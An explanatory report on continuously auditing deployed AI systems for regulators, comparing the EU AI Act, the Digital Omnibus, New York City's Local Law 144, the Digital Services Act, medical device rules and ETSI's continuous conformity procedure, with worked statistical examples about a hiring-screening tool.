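# Continuous quantitative auditing of deployed AI systems as regulatory evidence

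## What continuous auditing is and why one audit is not enough

Continuous auditing means collecting and assessing evidence about a system repeatedly, and largely automatically, while the system is in use. Accountants developed it around 1990 for large corporate computer systems, where yearly inspections examined records long after the events they described. Since 2022 researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence, which presents much the same difficulty. After a single audit, an organisation goes on using a system for months or years, during which the system or its inputs change. Continuous auditing would give regulators numerical evidence of how the system behaves now, which somebody other than its maker can check.

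### The parties and their terms

Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a month and buys a screening tool built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and assess text. The tool compares each application with the advertised requirements and either passes it to a recruiter or rejects it. The company that develops the tool and puts it on the market is the provider. If that company rents its language model from another developer, there are two providers, and evidence may have to come from both. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The regulator is the public authority that can demand evidence from providers and deployers and order changes.

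An audit is an assessment of a system against a stated standard, reported to someone who can act on it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a similar definition from a recent book on the subject, "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. He adds that an audit does not guarantee accountability, since other people still have to understand and use its results. He also doubts that a product team checking its own product is auditing; "evaluation" or "assurance" might be the better word.

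An auditor may work for the retailer, for an outside firm or for the regulator, and more independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have full access to the model and its training data, trusted outside auditors have partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and observe outputs.

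Monitoring and auditing use similar techniques, but different people are responsible for them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for auditors who work inside the organisations they examine. Under the IIA's *Continuous Auditing* (2015), management is responsible for monitoring, while auditors run their own tests and also test management's monitoring. The retailer's personnel department is monitoring when it watches a chart of rejections. The same chart becomes part of an audit when someone independent of the department assesses it against a standard and reports the result. Continuous auditing can be done at intervals. The IIA lets the frequency depend on the risk and the pace of the business, with daily checks for duplicate payments, monthly checks of purchase cards and quarterly checks of operating system updates.

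A conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a product meets specified requirements, often before it goes on sale. Post-market monitoring is a provider's legal duty to collect and analyse data on a product after it is in use. A single conformity assessment covers the product only as it was at the time, while post-market monitoring continues but relies on the provider to monitor its own product. Continuous auditing could combine ongoing assessment with outside oversight. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, puts the usual interval between audits at six to twelve months. It describes a method, also covered by a specification from the European standards body ETSI, in which assessment runs continuously and an authority uses the results to issue or revoke a certificate.

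### What changes after the auditor leaves

Suppose an outside firm audits the retailer's tool in January and finds that 6% of the applicants the tool rejected had met the advertised requirements. The retailer considers this tolerable and files the report.

A deployed AI system can change after an audit, probably most often because the provider updates it. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. The provider retrains the model from time to time, or replaces it with another under the same product name, and the January report then describes the earlier model. Other systems keep learning in live use. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a paper largely by officials of Malta's technology regulator, warn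 that such a system may meet situations that affect its behaviour for the worse.

The retailer can also change the tool or its use without changing the model. A recruiter might raise the pass mark or rewrite the instructions that accompany each application. A manager might start using the tool to rank existing staff for promotion, though the auditor tested it only on outside applicants.

The error rate can change even if nobody alters the tool. Suppose 4% of the tool's rejections for office jobs are mistakes, compared with 14% for warehouse jobs. In January, office applicants make up 80% of all rejections, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%. By June, the retailer is hiring for a new depot, and office applicants make up only 60% of rejections. The overall rate is now 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%, although the model, its settings and its accuracy on each kind of job are the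 same. Vadlamani and colleagues list such shifts in the data among the reasons why tests before deployment are insufficient. They also list changes in how users behave in response to a system's outputs. Applicants might, for example, learn which phrases get past the tool.

Ordering a new audit whenever something changes works only if the retailer knows about the change. The retailer knows when it raises the pass mark, but it may not know that the provider has retrained the model, and the mix of applicants can shift without anyone deciding it. Someone has to be measuring already to notice changes like the last two.

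### What a regulator needs from the evidence

To address this problem, evidence has to consist of dated, repeated measurements that an outsider can check. The retailer's case shows fairly clearly what is missing when evidence doesn't meet these requirements.

An applicant whom the tool rejected in June complains to the regulator. If the retailer can produce only the January report, the regulator learns that the tool was acceptable five months earlier, under different conditions. That finding may still hold, but the file contains no evidence either way. A report without a date would be worse, because no one could tell which version of the tool it described.

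Suppose the provider now sends a letter every month stating that the tool "continues to perform within expectations". After a year, the regulator has twelve dated documents and cannot tell from any of them whether the share of wrong rejections stayed at 6% or reached 11%. A metric, meaning a defined quantity computed from the system's behaviour, would settle that if the parties agreed on the definition, but they may not. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, in which the two sides relied on different metrics. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly labelled people as likely reoffenders. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, which means roughly that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group.

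Finally, suppose the retailer reports 7% every month, with the date and definition attached, but its personnel department picks the applications for re-reading and keeps no list of them. The figure may be right, but a department that picked easy cases would have produced the same report, and the regulator could not tell the difference. If the retailer had kept the list, the applications and the reviewers' verdicts, an outsider could recompute the 7% and draw a fresh selection to compare. These records would also protect an honest retailer. Diakopoulos notes that an audit's target has less room to contest what the audit means when the audit's quality is harder to fault.

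### Reading a number that comes from a sample

Nobody at the retailer knows the true rate of wrong rejections, because recruiters would have to re-read every application the tool rejected to find it. Instead, they re-read a random sample of those applications and use the rate of wrong rejections in it to estimate the true rate.

Suppose the threshold, the value at which the tool counts as failing the requirement, is 10%. In June the recruiters draw 200 rejected applications and find 16 from people who met the job's requirements, so they estimate the rate at 8%. Another 200 applications from the same month might have contained 12 such people, or 21. A confidence interval indicates how far off the estimate could be. It is a range computed from a sample by a method whose ranges contain the true value a stated share of the time. For 16 in 200, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95% interval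 from 5.0% to 12.6%. The 95% means that if the recruiters repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The June interval includes the threshold, so the sample does not show whether the tool complies. If the recruiters had read 2,000 applications and found 160 wrong rejections, the estimate would still be 8%, but the interval would run from 6.9% to 9.3%, entirely below the threshold. Reading ten times as many applications makes the interval about a third as wide.

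A regulator might ignore the interval and declare a breach whenever the estimate exceeds 10%. A tool with a true rate of 8% complies, but a random sample of 200 will still contain 21 or more wrong rejections about 12% of the time, and each such result is a false alarm. Repeating the audit keeps the evidence current, but under this rule it also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 79% over twelve monthly samples, and makes one close to certain in the long run. The rule would also pass a tool with a true rate of 12%, which is in breach, in more than a fifth of the months. For this reason, Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty".

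### From telephone bills to language models

Accountants faced many of these difficulties first. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), Groomer and Murthy proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a company's own programs that capture information of interest to auditors as the programs run. This made collecting evidence part of the system's normal operation.

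Two years later, *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described a working system from AT&T Bell Laboratories. It drew key figures from large paperless systems, compared them with standards and alerted the auditor when a figure departed too far from its standard. Tests that auditors normally ran once a year could run every day. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains the method with telephone billing. The metrics include the number of bills due and the number held back by data errors. Rules then connect such figures. For example, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held over. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that the method cost more to start than a traditional audit, and thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to decide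 how large a departure should trigger an alert.

In 1999 the Canadian and American accountancy institutes formally defined continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at virtually the same time as the events in question or shortly after (reproduced in Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018, *Continuous Auditing*). The emphasis on independence and written reports distinguished continuous auditing from a system that only alerts management to problems.

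Companies were slow to adopt continuous auditing. Siemens, which had more than 150 installations of the business software SAP, took part in a pilot that compared control settings with a baseline every night. Later work there suggested that about 62% of the controls could be tested automatically, so checks made every 18 to 24 months could run daily. According to the report on the pilot, also in the *Continuous Auditing* volume, preventing "alarm floods" is a critical task. In a 2006 survey, half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing, yet Chan and colleagues still describe adoption as nominal. Both can be true if most firms automated a test or two and left the yearly audit unchanged. Chan and colleagues also say that continuous auditing has become mainly a tool of internal audit departments, whose staff are employed by the company being audited.

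Continuous auditing in finance compares invoices and payments with accounting rules. Minkkinen and colleagues propose a nearly real-time system that automatically assesses whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left the word "principles" out of their definition, because a principle such as fairness has to become a norm or standard before anyone can audit it continuously. They then scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria, including automation, regular repetition and audit criteria fixed in advance. Only about a fifth were highly suitable (seven of 35 in the paper's text, eight of 38 in its table). More tellingly, only eight of the 38 in the table repeat their checks regularly. Minkkinen and colleagues also foresaw that software used to audit AI would itself need auditing, which could lead to an endless regress.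 They advised keeping the auditing system simple and transparent so that it is easier to check than the AI.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) takes up some of the technical details that proposal left aside. It addresses auditability, an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records that answer concrete questions about a system. It draws on two industrial projects, a federal agency's tool for extracting key information from environmental permits and a platform for analysing health data. The questions included how the extraction tool's average confidence in its extractions changed over time and whether the health platform had checked patients' consent when it collected data. AuditMAI has four steps: choosing the questions, setting up the collection of records that would answer them, collecting those records automatically while the system runs, and then analysing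 and reporting. The audit is therefore designed earlier, while the operator can still decide what to record.

The evidence for AuditMAI is thin so far. A prototype implements part of it, and its designers have left a full evaluation to future work. The auditors in the two projects were system operators, legal staff and analysts, not regulators, and the design does not require operators to show regulators the records.

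## What existing laws require and what they leave open

Several laws already require companies to produce evidence about AI systems in use. They differ in how often the evidence is due, whether the law fixes the metric, who measures, who checks the measurement and what happens after a bad result. These requirements can differ even for a single product, such as the retailer's screening tool. To be used for hiring in New York City, the tool needs an outside audit every year on a metric the city defines. For hiring in Paris, the provider of a newly launched tool will have to monitor it throughout its life, but only from December 2027 and on metrics the provider chooses.

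### Logs and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its heaviest duties concern two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The retailer's tool belongs in this group. The second is AI that is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the text as amended in July 2026.

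Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or support later monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. An auditor of a hiring tool would want the application, the score and the model version for every decision, but Article 12 does not clearly require them. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), which can be shorter than the gap between two audits.

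Article 72 places the main monitoring duty on the provider, who must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The wording comes close to continuous auditing, but the Act sets no interval and does not require the provider to send routine results to anyone. The provider must write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation that authorities can request.

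The Act also does not specify a metric. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare in the instructions for use which accuracy metrics it chose and what levels the system reached. If the provider declares that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 94% of applications, then at 20,000 applications a month the tool disagrees with them on 1,200. The declared figure would be the same whether those were all unqualified people whom the tool let through or all qualified people whom it rejected. A regulator could therefore hold the provider to its 94% without learning how many qualified people the tool rejected.

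A further difficulty is that the provider has the duty to evaluate compliance, but the retailer holds the applications and employs the recruiters who could re-read them. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and alert the authorities. Neither Article 26 nor Article 72 expressly requires the retailer to re-read a random sample of rejections. The provider could include such sampling in its instructions, and Article 26 would then arguably make it a legal duty, but a provider has little reason to ask for figures that may embarrass it.

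Article 73 sets a separate procedure for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

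For the retailer, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination, which a single rejection rarely reveals. Somebody has to compare rejection rates across groups to detect it, so the reporting duty depends on monitoring. Incident counts also mean little without the number of uses, just as crash counts for driverless cars mean little without the miles driven. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to report. The final guidance had not appeared by the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

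National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, do most of the checking. Article 74 gives them full access, remotely where appropriate, to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. They can also demand the system's logs under Article 21. No authority has to use these powers at set intervals. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it under Article 20.

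If one company, or companies in the same group, made both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead of the national authority, with some exceptions. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. The AI Office's powers would suit continuous auditing. Under Article 75a, the Office can order access to the system, require the company to retain any data the Office considers necessary, and appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance. If the retailer's provider rents its model from an unrelated developer, the national authority stays in charge. When that authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the Office has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

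General-purpose models also have their own rules. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can do so through an API, which lets one program send inputs to another and receive the outputs, and it can ask for source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Neither article specifies a metric or an interval. They don't forbid quarterly evaluations, but the AI Office would probably have to consult the board of member states' representatives and show one of the two grounds each time.

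### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of this. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 15, 19 to 21 and 26, classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for those systems and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were both late. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards and guidance were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

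The authorities were behind schedule. The Act required member states to give notice of their contact points by August 2025. By the Future of Privacy Forum's count, five had done so, and three more had done so provisionally.

The Omnibus also loosened Article 72. The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules by February 2026, with a template for monitoring plans and a list of what every plan must include. The Commission now only has to issue guidance, by 2 September 2027, with a template that the European Union describes as voluntary in recital 41. Providers must still have a monitoring plan. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justified the change as giving providers more flexibility.

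That argument has some merit, because a tool that screens job applications and one that reads X-rays need different measurements. But a binding list could have required every plan to state its metric, sampling method and interval while letting the provider choose the values. Without one, two providers of hiring tools may produce figures that nobody can compare, and authorities will have to argue over whether each plan is adequate. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only gained time. But the loss of the common template seems to be a substantive change, at least for monitoring.

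The Act may never apply to some systems already on the market. Under the amended Article 111, it covers a high-risk system launched before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, the launch date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design with no additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act's coverage of older systems will therefore depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant design change, which the Omnibus does not specify.

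Testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing such data. An amendment, the new Article 4a, makes this testing easier by letting deployers as well as providers use the data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These safeguards protect applicants, but on a strict reading they would also stop the retailer from showing an outside auditor the records behind a bias figure.

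### Whether the monitoring duties have any effect yet

Sources disagree about whether Articles 72 and 73 already bind providers. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as applicable to providers of Annex I systems since 2 August 2026, and describes the Omnibus as bringing the duties forward. Article 113 gives a basis for this reading. Its original version postponed the classification of Annex I systems "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, but the amended version postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

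However, both articles apply to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. In December 2025, Commission officials explained in slides, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Until then, they explained, duties elsewhere in the Act may apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides concern the proposal and use a different article, on the right to an explanation, as their example. But the final text postpones the same three sections as the proposal, so the same reasoning applies to these two articles.

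The amended Act supports the Commission's reading in two other places. Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to evaluate compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which no provider has to meet yet. Article 111 matters more, because it exempts systems already on the market from the whole Act except the prohibitions, not just from Chapter III. A provider that launched a hiring tool in October 2026 is therefore very unlikely to owe monitoring reports yet.

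Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026 but will have no practical effect until the postponed sections start to apply. A court could decide that they already have effect, but it would need to find a definition of "high-risk" outside Article 6. Duties under other laws, including incident reporting for medical devices, continue. Articles 91 and 92 do not depend on the high-risk classification, so the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

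### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower and more exact than the AI Act. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. It would cover the retailer's tool, which rejects people by itself, but not a tool whose score recruiters weighed equally with several other factors.

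The law's metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor calculates it for sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Suppose the retailer's tool assesses 240,000 applications in a year, 120,000 from men, 100,000 from women and 20,000 from people who did not state their sex. It passes 48,000 men, or 40%, and 32,000 women, or 32%. The impact ratio for women is 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80. The auditor leaves the other 20,000 applications out of the calculation and reports how many there were.

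Because the calculation covers a whole year, it can hide a change within the year. Suppose the provider replaced the model at the end of June:

| Period | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 24,000 of 60,000 (40%) | 18,000 of 50,000 (36%) | 0.90 |
| July to December | 24,000 of 60,000 (40%) | 14,000 of 50,000 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Whole year | 48,000 of 120,000 (40%) | 32,000 of 100,000 (32%) | 0.80 |

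The new model is clearly worse for women than the old one, and the published figure of 0.80 matches neither model. If the auditor had done the audit in July, the summary would have shown 0.90 for the next twelve months.

The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool's decisions are correct. A tool that rejected people by tossing a coin would score close to 1.0 for every large group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four fifths as a sign of adverse impact, and many auditors use that figure as a rule of thumb. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met its duties under the city's law. Publishing that ratio may supply evidence for a discrimination claim under another law, which gives the employer a reason not to publish.

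Few employers publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring its duty. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be because a company with a poor result could decide that the law did not cover its tool.

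*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people in the auditing market and concludes that New York City's Local Law 144 had not established an effective auditing regime. There were few audit reports, and auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and vendors and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

City enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller examined the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found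 one. In an announcement reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller attributed part of the failure to the difficulty of identifying employers that neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

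New York has the most precise metric of these regimes, but it has yielded little evidence because nobody knows which employers owe a report. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to register Annex III systems in a public database. Private deployers such as the retailer do not have to register, so a regulator would know that the tool exists but not who uses it.

### Audits and error rates under the Digital Services Act

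The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms, including the AI they use to rank, recommend and remove content. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars firms that have recently sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

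The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is wholly positive, the company has one month from receiving the recommendations to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. The AI Act does not require outside checks on a fixed schedule, with a mandatory response, for high-risk systems in use. But the auditor judges whether the company has met its legal duties, and many of those, such as reducing a risk to public debate, have no agreed metric.

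The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports every six months. These must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, separately for each official EU language. Since July 2025 companies have had to collect the figures for a common template. The Act itself does not specify how a company should establish that a decision was wrong. One platform might count only the removals that users successfully appeal. If users appeal 2% of removals and win half of those appeals, it reports an error rate of 1%. Another might have staff re-examine a random sample of removals and find errors in 7%. The two systems could be equally accurate, because most people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

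Platforms must also send the Commission their reasons for each content restriction without undue delay, for a public, machine-readable database. The records include whether the platform used automated means. None of these regimes comes closer to providing a continuous supply of evidence that outsiders can analyse. But the records contain the platform's own account of its decisions and generally not the content, so outsiders can count removals but cannot judge whether they were right.

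Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 says that the assessment of these systems starts from the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. The yearly platform audit may therefore become the AI Office's main routine evidence about systems such as a chatbot inside a search engine.

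### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators had to deal with changing software earlier than most other regulators. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI, that could mean a new application for every round of retraining. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

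Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer's plan for changing its software should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that flags suspected fractures in X-rays might permit retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set and wrongly flags at most 10% of the healthy images. A version that finds 96% of the fractures could be released to hospitals under this plan if it wrongly flags 8% of the healthy images, but not if it wrongly flags 12%.

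The manufacturer has thus committed to a metric and a threshold before it knows the result, and a regulator has agreed to both. Neither the AI Act nor Local Law 144 requires this. Under a related provision of the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. But a change control plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the software. If a hospital starts treating older patients and the unchanged model misses more fractures, the plan may not reveal the problem.

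Regulators have been trying to close that gap with evidence from devices in use. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect deterioration. In January 2026 it began accepting expressions of interest in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets manufacturers offer certain digital health devices before full authorisation if they collect and report performance data.

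EU law requires manufacturers to update a safety report every year for higher-risk medical devices, or every two years for a middle risk class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans, and the proposal went to Parliament and the member states for negotiation in 2026. The AI Act will also apply from August 2028, though Article 72 lets device makers add the monitoring it requires to their existing systems. In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. A national commission on AI in healthcare then gathered evidence until February 2026 on topics including how to keep patients safe as AI products change. These efforts would produce more data from real use, but they mostly still let the manufacturer choose the metric.

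### Bills before the US Congress

No general federal law in the United States requires this kind of evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals for the most advanced models, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is again a one-time assessment. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle test a model repeatedly without waiting for its developer's figures.

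### The regimes side by side

| Regime | How often? | Does the law fix the metric? | Who measures? | Who checks? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (practical effect from December 2027 or August 2028) | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval; serious incidents within 15 days at most | No. The provider declares its own | The provider, partly with the deployer's data | National authorities or the AI Office, when they choose to | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
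| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | When the Commission asks | No | The developer, or the AI Office in its own evaluation | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The Commission may request risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly | Yes, the impact ratio, but with no threshold | An independent auditor, with data from employers or vendors | The city agency, so far with little success | Nothing under this law for a low ratio; penalties for a missing audit or notice |
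| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Yearly audits and six-monthly reports | In part. It requires error rates but does not define an error | The platform | An independent auditor, then the Commission | The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month |
| US change control plans for medical devices | At each planned change | No, but the plan fixes a metric and threshold in advance | The manufacturer | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | The manufacturer cannot release the change under the plan |
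| EU safety reports on medical devices | Every one or two years for all but the lowest-risk class | No | The manufacturer | Certification bodies and national authorities | The manufacturer must take corrective action |

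## Turning a legal duty into a number and a threshold

Before a provider can show that its system has the "appropriate" accuracy the AI Act requires, someone has to decide what to count and how much error is too much. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) observes that concrete mappings from the Act's requirements to checks an assessor could carry out remain limited.

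ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, published in January 2026, sets out a detailed procedure. Fraunhofer FOKUS says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in writing the specification, which it describes as the first for tracking regulatory requirements on AI continuously and automatically.

ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not mandate the method, but expects that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that the ETSI specification is not a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the specification therefore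 gains evidence but not this legal presumption.

### From legal text to report

The procedure has six steps. In the first, scoping, the provider lists in one document every requirement that applies to the system, whether from laws, standards, contracts or its own policies. Where two requirements conflict, binding law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy.

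The provider next operationalises the requirements, which means turning them into something a machine can measure. It works down from broad qualities, such as accuracy and avoidance of unwanted bias, to specific risks, then to requirements, metrics and methods of measurement. One risk under unwanted bias is that the retailer's screening tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The requirement would be that it treats them alike. The metric could be the difference between the two groups' rates of wrong rejection, and recruiters could measure it by re-reading a random sample of applications every month.

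The provider records all this in a machine-readable file, which also configures the assessment software. The file must state how often each requirement is assessed, and the provider must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and setting. Interested parties review and approve the file at the start, and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. If the provider uses another company's language model, the file can configure the software to fetch the model developer's assessment results, so that each company is responsible for its own component.

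The other four steps repeat for as long as the system runs. In evidence gathering, software collects material such as logs and outputs, then computes the metrics, on a schedule or after an event such as an update. In automated analysis, it compares the results with the thresholds. The reporting step produces an assessment report with a conformity status, which changes if the results miss the thresholds. In follow-up, the provider corrects any problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

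The report can then take one of three paths. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records its status. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and the underlying evidence and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the results, issues or revokes a certificate, and shares liability with the provider. The certification body may start from a self-assessment, so it may be the only outsider to have examined the system.

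### The leak rate example

ETSI illustrates the procedure with two invented companies. One makes an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for human staff. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in the summaries or the system's logs.

The company derives its requirement from Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy and robustness, and Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law), which requires data protection by design. The requirement is that no readable personal data should appear in answers or logs. The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scanner combines a language model that recognises names with a search for patterns such as phone numbers. It runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new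 version. The report for July 2025 gives a leak rate of 0.3%, the result "pass" and the status "conformant".

An outsider can trace this figure back to the law, which isn't possible under most of the regimes in the previous section. But the report leaves out how many texts were scanned, how the company chose them and how many leaks were found. Without the sample size, nobody can judge whether 0.3% is convincingly below 0.5%. The scanner runs weekly, but the report has only one figure for the whole month, so a reader cannot tell whether the system failed in any single week. The report links to an evidence file, which may contain some of the missing information.

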